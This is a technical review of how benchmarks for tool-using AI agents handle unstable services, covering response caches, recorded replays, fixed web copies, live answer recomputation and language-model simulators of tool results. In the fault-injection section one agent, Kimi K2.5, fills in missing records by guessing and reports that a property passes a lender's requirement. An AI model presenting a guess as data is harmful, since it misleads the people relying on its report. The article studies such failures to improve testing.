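Developers have to program every function in a coded test service, which limits how many functions an agent can use. ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, avoided this work by letting agents call real services. It used more than 16,000 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where companies and individuals offer their APIs. ToolBench's developers had no control over these services, and some soon changed or disappeared.

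### ToolBench's falling scores

Within months of ToolBench's release, Guo and colleagues reran four methods on one group of its tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench data, each with chain of thought and with depth-first search. Chain of thought follows a single line of reasoning and tool calls, while depth-first search lets the agent back up and try another branch.

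| Method | Reported pass rate | Reproduced pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, depth-first search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, chain of thought | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, depth-first search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

ToolLLaMA with depth-first search fell from first place to third.

Failing services probably weren't the only cause, because ToolBench's grader was inconsistent. The grader, a version of GPT-3.5, first classified each task as solvable or unsolvable, and tasks classified as unsolvable counted as passes. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the number classified as solvable ranged from 116 to 168. Three repeats of GPT-3.5 with chain of thought gave pass rates from 31.5% to 37.5%, and three with depth-first search gave 46.5% to 55.0%. GPT-3.5's declines in the table are therefore similar to or smaller than the differences between repeats.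 ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is much harder to explain this way.

Guo and colleagues also tested the services directly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote calls to ToolBench's 16,464 functions, and only 44.4% succeeded. Another 6.4% failed for lack of authorisation, and the remaining 49.2% were labelled "not available". That label is misleading because more than half of those calls failed due to errors in the local processing of ToolBench's documentation, which don't show whether the services were available. Excluding these calls, the success rate is about 60%. A further 591 calls failed because of their parameters, which could mean that a service had changed or that GPT-4 Turbo had written a bad call.

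### What the cache covers

StableToolBench was built to address these problems. Its server tries the cache first, then the real service, and finally GPT-4 Turbo, and it adds each new result to the cache. The cache held 164,980 responses when the paper's experiments ended.

About 83% of the stored responses came from experiments by Guo and colleagues, and the rest came from ToolBench's own records. To measure coverage, they ran eight combinations of model and method against three versions of the cache. Four used older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose earlier runs had helped fill the cache, and the other four used newer versions.

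| Version of the cache | Stored responses | Calls found, older models | Calls found, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench records only | 28,388 | 11.6–11.7% | 11.4–11.8% |
| Partly filled | 151,152 | 34.5–36.2% | 34.5–35.1% |
| Final | 164,980 | 96.5–97.0% | 75.8–91.4% |

The last 8% of the cache's entries raised the hit rate for older models from about 35% to 97%. Those entries probably came from runs on the test tasks themselves. A cache's coverage therefore depends on whether earlier agents made the same calls, and its size is a poor measure of that.

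The newer models had hit rates of 88–91% with chain of thought but only 76–78% with depth-first search, perhaps because an agent that tries several branches makes more unusual calls. These differences compound over a task. If cache hits were independent, a five-call run would use only stored results 86% of the time at a 97% hit rate, but 25% at a 76% hit rate.

An agent that works like its predecessors therefore gets mostly stored results, while one that takes a new approach relies more on live services and on responses made up by GPT-4 Turbo. This may partly explain differences in their scores. The order of testing can also affect results, because the response to the first agent that makes an unusual call is stored and reused for every later agent, even if GPT-4 Turbo made it up. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the cache may not stay effective as new methods appear, and they planned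 to keep updating it slowly. The newest model they tested was an early GPT-4 Turbo, so these hit rates may not hold for current agents.

### Disabling half the tools

Guo and colleagues tested stability by disabling some of the tools that still worked. In ToolBench's original setup, an agent that called a disabled tool got a message saying the API had returned no useful information. Scores fell considerably as the share of disabled tools rose.

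They then repeated the experiment with their own server, which sent every call to a disabled tool straight to the simulator. This time, scores barely changed with half the tools disabled, ranging from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.7 across eight combinations of model and method. Changing the version or temperature of the simulator's GPT-4 Turbo model had a somewhat larger effect, up to 4.1 points.

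Guo and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is stable. Stability is useful for some purposes, such as comparing how well two models plan, where the result shouldn't depend on whether a weather site was down during the test.

The same result can also mean that the benchmark no longer measures whether a tool works. The simulator's instructions tell GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and to write a useful response even if the stored examples are mostly error messages. An agent calling a service that no longer works therefore gets what looks like a success, so it has no reason to try another tool or tell the user that it couldn't find the information. In the first experiment, agents did worse when they could see the failures, and the server removed that difficulty from the test.

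Stable scores don't show that the simulator's results were accurate either. The grader, GPT-4 Turbo, decides whether the agent's answer solves the task, but it has no known correct answer to compare it with, so an answer based on an invented weather forecast can pass as easily as one based on a real forecast. The grader also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 74% of 50 sampled answers.

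### Plausible results and correct results

Guo and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare real and simulated responses to the same calls, using 70 working APIs. The annotators judged which response looked more like a real API's, which followed the documented format better, and which better answered the request. They often judged the two equal, and otherwise tended to favour the simulated response. In a second check, one person compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and judged 90% of them reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain. Because the sample was small, the true share of reasonable responses could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

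Neither check tested whether the responses were true, and Guo and colleagues say they don't require this. In their example, a simulated weather service needs only to give a reasonable temperature, even if it differs from the real one. The annotators' preference for simulated responses may reflect a lack of realism, since the simulator's instructions call for rich and practical content, while real services often return sparse or awkward data.

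Plausibility is an especially weak standard when one call depends on another. Suppose the agent helping Maya Lindgren searches for Thursday flights, and the simulator invents one that leaves at 9:40. The agent then calls a second function to check the seats. For this call, the simulator receives that function's documentation, some stored examples and the new arguments, but not the earlier search result. It might report seats on a different aircraft or describe the flight as leaving at noon. Each response could pass a plausibility check even though the two contradict each other.

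### Caches built from reference dialogues

A benchmark can also build a small, separate cache for each task from that task's reference trajectory. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) used two caches of this kind to compare 16 ways of training agents.

GTA is a benchmark of 229 tasks for general-purpose tool agents. According to Kim and colleagues, its evaluation program first looks in the recorded dialogue for a call with the same tool name and arguments. If it finds no match, it sends text-recognition and search calls to GPT-4o and runs the other tools live. An agent that makes a sensible but unrecorded call can therefore still get a useful result.

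For ToolBench, where many services now require payment, limit their traffic or no longer exist, Kim and colleagues wrote an offline program that works in three steps:

1. If the recording contains the same tool and arguments, the program returns the stored result.
2. If it doesn't, an optional fuzzy match picks the stored call to the same tool whose arguments overlap most with the agent's.
3. If the recording has no usable call to that tool, the program returns an error stating that it has no cached response.

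The program measures overlap by dividing the number of words the two sets of arguments share by the number of distinct words across the two sets. The fuzzy match is meant for harmless differences, such as capital letters or an extra field, but it can also return the answer to a different question. Suppose the recording contains one flight search, from Oslo to Rome on Thursday, and the tested agent searches the same route for Friday. Counting only the values, the calls share two words (Oslo and Rome) out of four, an overlap of 0.5. The rule as described has no minimum overlap, so the agent would receive Thursday's flights and might offer Maya one of them for Friday.

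An agent that called a different tool, such as one that lists the cheapest fare for each day, would instead get an error. Kim and colleagues prefer an error to an invented response because the agent can recover by making another call. That reason is sound, but only calls close to the recorded ones will work, so to recover, the agent partly has to guess what the earlier agent did. The fuzzy match is also somewhat at odds with this reasoning, since it can return a wrong result without warning before the program reaches the error.

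Recorded results help here because the grader compares the agent's final answer with facts in the recorded answer, such as names, dates and numbers. If a live service returned newer facts, a correct answer could look wrong. All 16 training methods also faced the same rules, although a method that kept its agent close to the recorded path would have had an advantage. Kim and colleagues give no hit rates, so it isn't clear how often agents received an error or another call's result.

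### Services that still work but return something else

More recent benchmarks often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call functions on many servers. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the results from these servers go out of date. They took 246 successful recorded runs and repeated their calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned a different result. 0.4% failed because of an identifiable change, such as a new format or missing data.

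The percentages leave out another 320 calls that failed for reasons the program couldn't identify. Even if all of them were permanent failures, breakage would account for at most 26% of all calls. So the main problem had become changing data rather than dead services. An exact match is a strict test, though, and some of the changed results might still have supported the same answer.

The rate also varied by subject. Servers for software developers reproduced 90% of their results, because much of their content has fixed versions. Scholarly and government sources that rank search results reproduced 19–25%. A fixed answer key would therefore go out of date much faster for some tasks than others.

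Kamiński and colleagues responded by replaying recorded results during testing. Like TOOLSANDBOX's milestones, their scoring checks for required effects, such as a value that must appear in a tool result, in any workable order. But a call without a close enough match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails. The program can also run agents against live servers, where new routes would work, but the published leaderboard doesn't use this mode because scores would depend on the date of the test.

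This choice may lower scores considerably. Human annotators reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, which passed about half its tasks. They agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the results overall, which implies that they disputed nearly half the failures. Some of these disputes have causes other than missing recordings. The scorer also rejects a tool that does the same job as the recorded one but isn't on its list of alternatives, and an agent can fail for asking a sensible question. Kamiński and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds on what the agents can do. They checked only this model, so they can't say whether the strict scoring lowers every model's score equally or also changes the ranking.

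### Fixed copies of web pages

Search tasks raise the same problem when the pages containing the answer change or become inaccessible. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on two sets of search tasks, once with live web access and once with fixed copies of pages. They made the copies by downloading the reference sources that the benchmarks provide, and checked the contents by hand. The agent program was the same in both conditions.

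| Task set | Model | Live access | Fixed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were higher with the fixed copies. In the live runs, Zhu and colleagues found that some reference pages had disappeared after a site update and that some sites blocked automated visitors with empty or garbled text. Other pages came back full of advertisements and menus, which used up the model's limited space for text. Qwen3-30B-A3B took the same average number of steps in both conditions but read about 127,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task with live access and 17,000 with the copies.

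Some failures on live sites therefore had little to do with the model's ability to search. But Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference between the columns to unreliable websites. The copied collection would be easier to search even if every live site worked perfectly, because it starts from the pages that contain the answer and presents them in a cleaner form, so an agent has fewer irrelevant pages to reject.

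The gap between models also depended on whether they had live access or fixed copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 46.5 points with live access and by 19.5 with fixed copies. On the research tasks, the gap grew from 4.3 points with live access to 35 with fixed copies. The live result may still be more useful to a developer whose agent will search the open web, despite its instability, because it reflects how the agent copes with blocked and cluttered pages.

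The agent program around the model could affect scores even more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.8% on the research tasks with the benchmark's original program and 26.3% with UniACE's, both with live access. A score from fixed copies is therefore comparable with a live score only if the rest of the setup stays the same.

### Working out the answer during the test

Another approach is to keep the services live and update the answer key. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 101 tasks that use 41 MCP servers. A stored answer could be wrong within hours for some of them. For example, one task is to list the titles and web addresses of the five newest unresolved issues in the code repository of Kubernetes, a program for managing servers.

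Each task comes with a tested plan that lists the calls to make and the code for extracting the answer from their results. When a test begins, a reference agent follows the plan while the tested agent works on the same task. A language model then compares their outputs. The tested agent can get full marks without following the plan if it reaches the right answer. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on fewer than 60% of the tasks.

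This largely solves the problem of outdated answers, but Yin and colleagues report that experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans, more than an hour per task. If a service changes the format of its calls, someone has to revise the plan again. The reference agent can also make mistakes, because it is a language model, GPT-4.1. The same model judges the outputs.

The method suits searches better than changes to shared data. If the reference agent and the tested agent both tried to move Maya's reservation, whichever acted second would find it already moved. The agents would need separate accounts or separate copies of the airline's records.

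A task's difficulty can also change, even when its reference answer is recomputed. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must find every Airbnb property within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena that costs $150–160 for a night 60 days away. This is easier when one property qualifies than when twenty do, even if the reference answer is correct both times. Testing two agents at the same time would make their scores easier to compare.

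*LiveMCPBench* (2025) uses a language model as a judge instead of a reference answer. The model checks the agent's calls and results against a list of key points, such as subtasks that any successful run must complete. This allows for changing data and different ways of completing a task, and new tasks need less preparation. Yin and colleagues object that such a judge has no verifiable answer to work from. The objection is strong when a task requires a specific fact, since an agent can complete every listed subtask and still report the wrong answer.

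*MCP-AgentBench* (2025) instead restricted which services it used. From 369 candidate servers, it kept 33 that were stable, worked mainly with text and didn't store state between tasks. It excluded those that did store state because each test would need the right starting data and a reliable reset. Excluding them makes the tests easier to repeat but leaves out much of what agents do for customers, including changing a reservation. A server without stored state can still return new results, as a weather service does every day.

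### Rebuilding the workspace behind a recording

A recording can also help developers build a working test environment. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) builds such environments for coding agents from anonymised records of real users' sessions. Each record shows what the agent read and which commands it ran, but doesn't contain a complete copy of the user's computer.

Language-model agents reconstruct the missing parts. They restore files whose contents appear in the record, download public data where possible, and infer other contents from the surrounding code. They also work out which software the user had at the start. If the recorded agent installed a package halfway through, the rebuilt environment must not start with it.

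The program then repeats the recorded calls in order and runs them in the rebuilt environment. For each call t, a language model compares the new result with the recorded one and gives a score mₜ from 0 to 1. The replay score is the average over n scored calls:

replay score = (1/n) Σₜ mₜ.

For example, a recorded test command may have reported two failures, but the rebuilt project can't start because a configuration file is missing. The low score for that call helps locate the problem, and an agent fixes it before the program tries again. This usually repeats for up to three rounds, and then a person checks the result.

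In a calibration study, 132 rebuilt environments had an average replay score of 0.92, and 90% scored at least 0.8. Among cases scored both before and after repairs, the average rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The repairs helped most in environments with low initial scores. In the easiest group, the full procedure scored slightly lower than a simpler one that fixed only startup problems (0.93 against 0.99), though this comparison used fewer than 30 cases. Human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 reconstructed sets of files.

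Once the environment is ready, the tested agent runs its own commands in it. Even a command that was never recorded gets a real result from the rebuilt files and software, so the test is on-policy although it began with someone else's session.

The replay score covers only the original agent's actions. If that agent never opened a file, a model may have invented the file's contents, and a new agent could be the first to discover that they don't fit the rest of the project. Shi and colleagues report that some tasks still lacked essential files after human checks. They exclude tasks that depend on remote systems or services requiring a login when these can't be reproduced. They could include a session in which an agent edited a booking website, but not one in which it changed Maya's reservation through the airline's own system.

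## Tool results written by a language model

When developers can't rebuild a service, such as an airline's booking system or a hospital's patient records, a benchmark can use a language model to write the tool results. Researchers can then test agents in almost any line of work, but mistakes by the model writing the results can affect the agent's score.

Researchers have checked simulators by running the same agents with real and simulated tools, by comparing simulated results with the output of a program that executes the tool call, and by changing the simulator while keeping the agents the same.

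### How a simulator keeps track of state

The simulator in StableToolBench, the benchmark with a response cache, doesn't see an agent's earlier calls, so its results can contradict each other. The one in OccuBench, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, also reads the conversation so far. Hu and colleagues write one of its steps as

(sₖ₊₁, oₖ₊₁) = f(sₖ, aₖ; c),

where s is the state, a is the agent's call, o is the result and c is the configuration that the simulator receives at the start, including the rules and the starting state. The formula resembles the one for a coded test service, but here the model has to work out s from the configuration and the conversation at every step.

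*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two simulators that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded runs. Its formula leaves the state out and predicts the next result directly from the configuration, the history h and the current call:

ôₖ₊₁ = f(c, hₖ, aₖ).

Suppose the Thursday flight that Maya Lindgren wants starts with four free seats. The agent books one for her and later one for another passenger. After 20 more calls, it asks how many seats are left. A database would return two. The simulator has to find the original number and both bookings in a long text, then subtract. If it overlooks one booking, it returns three, and later results may build on that error. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent loss of earlier changes "state drift".

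*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) measured drift in two types of simulator. Ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, passed 96.1% of state checks in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25. Diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes, went from 96.8% to 91.7%. The error rate more than doubled in both cases. OccuBench tasks average about 16 calls. If 4% of results were wrong, which is close to the early failure rate for ordinary models, and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 16-call runs would contain at least one error.

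Some newer simulators keep a separate record of the state. *Gecko* (2026) gives the simulator a compact summary of what earlier calls changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a state tracker that turns the history into a stored description of the session. Its simulator is also instructed to treat anything missing from that description as unknown. Without this rule, the simulator might report that a file doesn't exist just because the agent hasn't opened it yet. A stored record makes the simulator less likely to lose track of earlier changes, but a language model can still enter the wrong change in it.

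### Agents with real and simulated tools

Human annotators often found responses from StableToolBench's simulator as convincing as real ones. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated responses also lead agents to similar results. They compared real services with two simulators: GPT-4o, given only instructions, and MirrorAPI, which they had trained to simulate tool responses.

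MirrorAPI is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses for 7,437 functions on RapidAPI, the marketplace that ToolBench had used. GPT-4o wrote some of the pairs to fill gaps. Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect parameters so that the simulator would learn when to return an error.

The first test compared simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences two texts share.

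| Type of call | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, function in the training data | 10.0–14.8 | 74.2–86.3 |
| Successful, new function | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Failed, new function | 10.7 | 89.9 |

MirrorAPI came much closer to the real responses, but its advantage was smaller for successful calls to functions it hadn't been trained on. Errors were easier to reproduce, perhaps because many services use the same standard error messages.

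Guo and colleagues needed new tasks to compare agents because many services behind StableToolBench's own tasks had stopped working. The simulated versions always responded, so agents using them would have had an unfair advantage. The researchers picked two to five working functions at a time and had GPT-4o write requests that needed them. They removed requests that seemed unsolvable, ran agents on the rest with the real services, and then dropped every request that involved an unavailable tool, which left 158.

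GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA each worked on these requests with chain of thought and, separately, with depth-first search. For all six combinations, the pass rate with MirrorAPI was close to the rate with real services, while the rate with GPT-4o as the simulator was much lower. Guo and colleagues show these pass rates only in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the gap between MirrorAPI and real services is uncertain. The GPT-4o result still shows that an agent can do worse with plausible simulated responses than with real ones.

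MirrorAPI's close match was measured under favourable conditions. Its training data covered nearly all the functions the researchers collected, so the agents probably used few that were new to it. The selection of requests also excluded broken services, and Guo and colleagues concede that they didn't address connection failures. They also report a close match on a second measure, which is whether the final answer covers everything the user asked for. But the judge is instructed not to check the facts, so an answer with an invented exchange rate could score as well as one with the real rate.

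Another experiment used a version of MirrorAPI trained on StableToolBench's stored responses. The pass rates from this experiment have no equivalent from live APIs to compare against, but they suggest that simulation has a side effect.

| Agent | Chain of thought | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.9% | 26.4% |
| ToolLLaMA | 22.8% | 22.9% |

Depth-first search made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because few simulated tools failed, so agents rarely needed to back up and try something else. In older runs with real services, where many tools failed, GPT-4 passed 18.5% of tasks with depth-first search and 14.3% with chain of thought. But ToolLLaMA gained nothing from depth-first search even in those runs, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

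### Simulated services written as code

A language model can also write the code of a simulated service instead of its individual results. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark, which are hard to include in a public benchmark because every call involves somebody's account.

The researchers made valid calls to the real applications from test accounts. A language model then altered these calls to provoke errors, for example by removing a required field or combining contradictory parameters. A model used the recorded responses to write a Python program for each function. These programs read and change a stored set of user data, and together they form a coded test service. The code can contain mistakes, but a long conversation won't cause it to lose earlier changes.

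Wang and colleagues checked all 14 Lark functions against 50 real calls, half of which had succeeded and half failed. Before each call, they restored the user's data to its state when the call was originally made. Otherwise, a program with correct logic might have failed because a contact was missing.

The programs agreed with Lark on whether a call should succeed in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). Simulated tools based only on documentation agreed in 29 cases (58%). They rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The text of their responses was also much less like Lark's. The recorded calls probably helped so much because documentation often leaves out the conditions that cause an error.

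With only 50 calls, the programs' true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. The test also covered only one application. Because it corrected the state before every call, it does not measure how often an early error could change later results in a full run.

### Predicted changes checked by a program

A simulator that is given the exact state can still get the effect of a tool call wrong. Liu and colleagues isolated this kind of error by supplying the state, so that models didn't have to rely on memory.

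They had GPT-4o mini call functions in 191 coded environments, while a program executed each call and saved the state before and after it. From these records they selected 400 calls in 167 environments. For each one, the tested model received the full starting state s, the call a and the function's code. It had to predict the result, ô, and a list of changes to the state, Δ̂. The scoring program then applied those changes:

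ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂).

A prediction counted as correct only if ŝ′ was identical to s′, the state that execution produced. The table shows how often this happened. The "no change" column includes calls that failed and calls that only read data. The last two columns combine all calls that should have changed the state, the first without reasoning before the answer and the second with it.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Any change | Any change, with reasoning |
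|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17.0% | 24% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12.0% | 16% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16.0% | 22% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14.0% | 28% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

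All seven models could identify calls that should change nothing, but each got less than a quarter of the other calls right. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 considerably and made little difference to the rest.

Only DeepSeek-V3.2 got steadily worse as the number of changes grew. The other models did slightly better with 7–12 changes than with 3–6, because some large updates follow a simple pattern. For example, blocking a rental property for ten days in a row adds ten records that differ only in their dates. Confirming a one-time passcode changes only five fields, but every model got this update wrong. The fields are in three different parts of the state, and each needs its own value.

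Some of the groups with many changes contained only four to six calls. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models got 53–81% right with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. Accuracy rose to 6–24% with seven changes before falling again.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Exact matching makes these models look worse than they would be as simulators. In the passcode example, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because its confirmation time was 34 seconds off, which would make no difference to most agents. In another example, GPT-5.4 correctly updated the record of some returned equipment but gave the new log entry a different identifier from the one the program had generated. No model could have worked out either value from the code.

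For each of six models, Liu and colleagues found such values in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if those failures contained no other error and were counted as correct, the models would have got only 30–42% of these calls right.

Exact text matching can also be a misleading measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the results for failed calls, although it always predicted the state correctly. It usually wrote only the error message, such as "Security not found", without the data fields around it. With reasoning, its match rate across all results rose from 25.5% to about 65%.

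Other errors would mislead any agent. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, which the coded environment accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. The models were given the function's code, which contained none of these rules.

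An agent can't always tell from a tool result that the simulator has updated the state incorrectly. When DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 simulated calls that should have changed five fields, 73–90% of the wrong states they produced came with exactly the right tool result. Maya's agent might read that her flight had changed, even though the simulator had failed to free her old seat. The mistake would matter only if a later call depended on that seat.

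Training can improve a simulator's overall accuracy, but predicting several changes remains difficult. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters that predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best general model without reasoning. When there were five changes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 2%.

### The same agents under three simulators

OccuBench normally uses Gemini 3 Flash as its simulator. To find out how much this choice matters, Hu and colleagues also tested eight agents with two other simulators. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

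| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
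| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent under every simulator, yet all eight agents did worst when GPT-5.2 wrote the tool results. Hu and colleagues conclude that a strong agent isn't necessarily a strong simulator. However, the choice of tasks may partly explain these low scores. Hu and colleagues created the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and removed any that agents never solved under that simulator, so some of the remaining tasks may depend on details that only Gemini 3 Flash supplies.

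Hu and colleagues describe three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the tools and failed when GPT-5.2 did. In one, Claude had to process the return of an item with a cracked casing and a lithium battery. It looked up the order, and both simulators gave a delivery date of November 10, 2023 and a return window of 30 days. It then submitted a safety check, and both simulators allowed the item to be shipped. When it asked to authorize the return, Gemini 3 Flash approved the request. GPT-5.2 compared the delivery date with a current date in 2026 and returned an error because the window had expired.

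Hu and colleagues classify the refusal as an invented rule because the task description didn't call for a date check, and the refusal did make the task impossible. But a real shop with a 30-day window might well refuse a return after more than two years, so GPT-5.2 may have simulated a shop more realistically by departing from the task description.

The blame is also unclear in the other two cases. In an emergency department task, GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that weren't in the starting state, and the agent moved a patient into one of them. The agent also made a mistake, because its instructions said to use the room that another patient was leaving, but it had no chance to make that mistake with Gemini 3 Flash. In a support-desk task, GPT-5.2 left the right specialist out of a staff list. According to the published transcript, the agent had asked for staff in tier 3 or above, and the specialist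 was in tier 2. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent had asked for tier 2 or above.

### How far the rankings agreed

The rankings of the eight agents with Gemini 3 Flash and with Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same top three and agreed on 24 of the 28 pairs of agents (85.7%). Hu and colleagues describe the four disagreements as small differences between agents in the middle of the ranking, but at least one was not small. Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10.2 points with Gemini 3 Flash and lost to it by 2.3 points with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

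Agreement on rankings is also a weak test of a simulator, because one whose completion rates are far too low could still produce a roughly similar ranking. By the scores in the table, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 21 of the 28 pairs, with one tie, even though the average completion rate was less than half as high with GPT-5.2.

### Incomplete data and other faults

Simulators can produce faults on request, which would be difficult or harmful with a real service. StableToolBench's simulator had instructions to avoid errors, whereas Hu and colleagues told a simulator to introduce two faults per task, each lasting two consecutive calls, after which a repeated call would return normal results.

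Without faults, nine agents completed an average of 67.5% of tasks. The average fell to 62.6% with visible errors, such as timeouts, and to 53.4% with silent faults, in which the agent received a normal-looking result with a shortened list, a missing field or an outdated value. The loss from silent faults ranged from 6.8 points for MiniMax M2.7 to 23.5 for Kimi K2.5.

A mixture of visible and silent faults gave an average of 54.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that silent faults alone are the hardest condition, but five of the nine agents did worse with the mixture. The evidence that silent faults are harder than visible ones is much stronger.

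In one task, an agent had to decide whether the income from a block of 15 apartments was at least 1.20 times its debt payments, as a lender required. The simulator returned records for only two apartments. Claude Opus 4.6 detected that records were missing, repeated the call and received all 15. It correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the requirement. Kimi K2.5 also repeated the call, but the fault was still active and it received the same two records. It then treated the other 13 apartments as similar, calculated a ratio of 1.72 and reported that the property passed.

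Both agents retried once, so lucky timing played a part. Kimi K2.5 still made a serious mistake by treating a guess as data. A benchmark that returned only complete records would not have exposed this mistake.

An accidental omission by the simulator looks the same to an agent as a deliberate fault, so the 14-point drop also gives a rough idea of how much such omissions could lower scores in an ordinary test.

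### Domains with no test environment

The main argument for simulators is that without them there would often be no test. Hu and colleagues call the many jobs that depend on closed systems the "untestable majority". With a simulator, they could cover 100 kinds of work by writing configurations instead of coding a service for each.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* adds that a simulator gives developers control over the situation. For example, they can specify a computer with 2 GB of free disk space and have a software installation fail partway through. The paper also reports that agents trained partly in simulated environments improved more than agents trained only in real ones. This supports training agents in simulation, but it doesn't establish that simulated test scores are accurate, because agents can also benefit from unrealistic practice.

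Hu and colleagues argue that a simulator reproduces the logic of a job but not its data. A language model simulating a drug-interaction check should return the right kind of warning, but it makes up the details. Their benchmark can therefore test whether an agent checks the right things in the right order. For work that depends on exact figures, Hu and colleagues recommend testing in a real environment as well.

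This is a reasonable defence as long as the simulator gets the logic right, but the models in EnvSimBench often didn't, even when they were given the code. An OccuBench simulator works from a description of the rules instead of code. However, it has to write only the results that the agent sees, which is easier than predicting every change to a database.

Hu and colleagues also concede that a simulator is "part of the evaluation apparatus, not a neutral observer". They advise researchers to check a simulator's quality before drawing conclusions, or to recheck that every task can be solved whenever they change the simulator. Both checks are worthwhile, but confirming that a task can be solved in a simulated hospital doesn't show that the hospital works like a real one.

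The same problem limits the comparison between simulators. The 24 matching pairs show that replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen 3.5 Plus changes the ranking only moderately. No agent in the experiment used a real hospital system or a real shop, so the match can't show that either simulator resembles one. Hu and colleagues nevertheless take the match as confirmation that simulated tests are reliable when the simulator is good enough.

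Language models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Three models in EnvSimBench gave the same false reason for rejecting the wildlife sightings. In the task with the returned equipment, four models gave the item the same incorrect status, a plausible word that appeared nowhere in the function's code. A comparison between those models would have counted this as agreement. Liu and colleagues could identify the error only because a program had executed the call.

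Liu and colleagues state that a simulator needs separate validation where no such program exists. A hospital could do some of this validation without giving the agent access to live patient records, by following the method Wang and colleagues used for Lark. Its staff could take a sample of past successful and failed calls to the patient system, restore the records to their state before each call, and compare the simulator's results with the real ones.

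## Safety tests with simulated tools

To find out whether an agent would do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's records, a tester has to give it the chance. But if the delete function is real, an agent that fails the test destroys real records.

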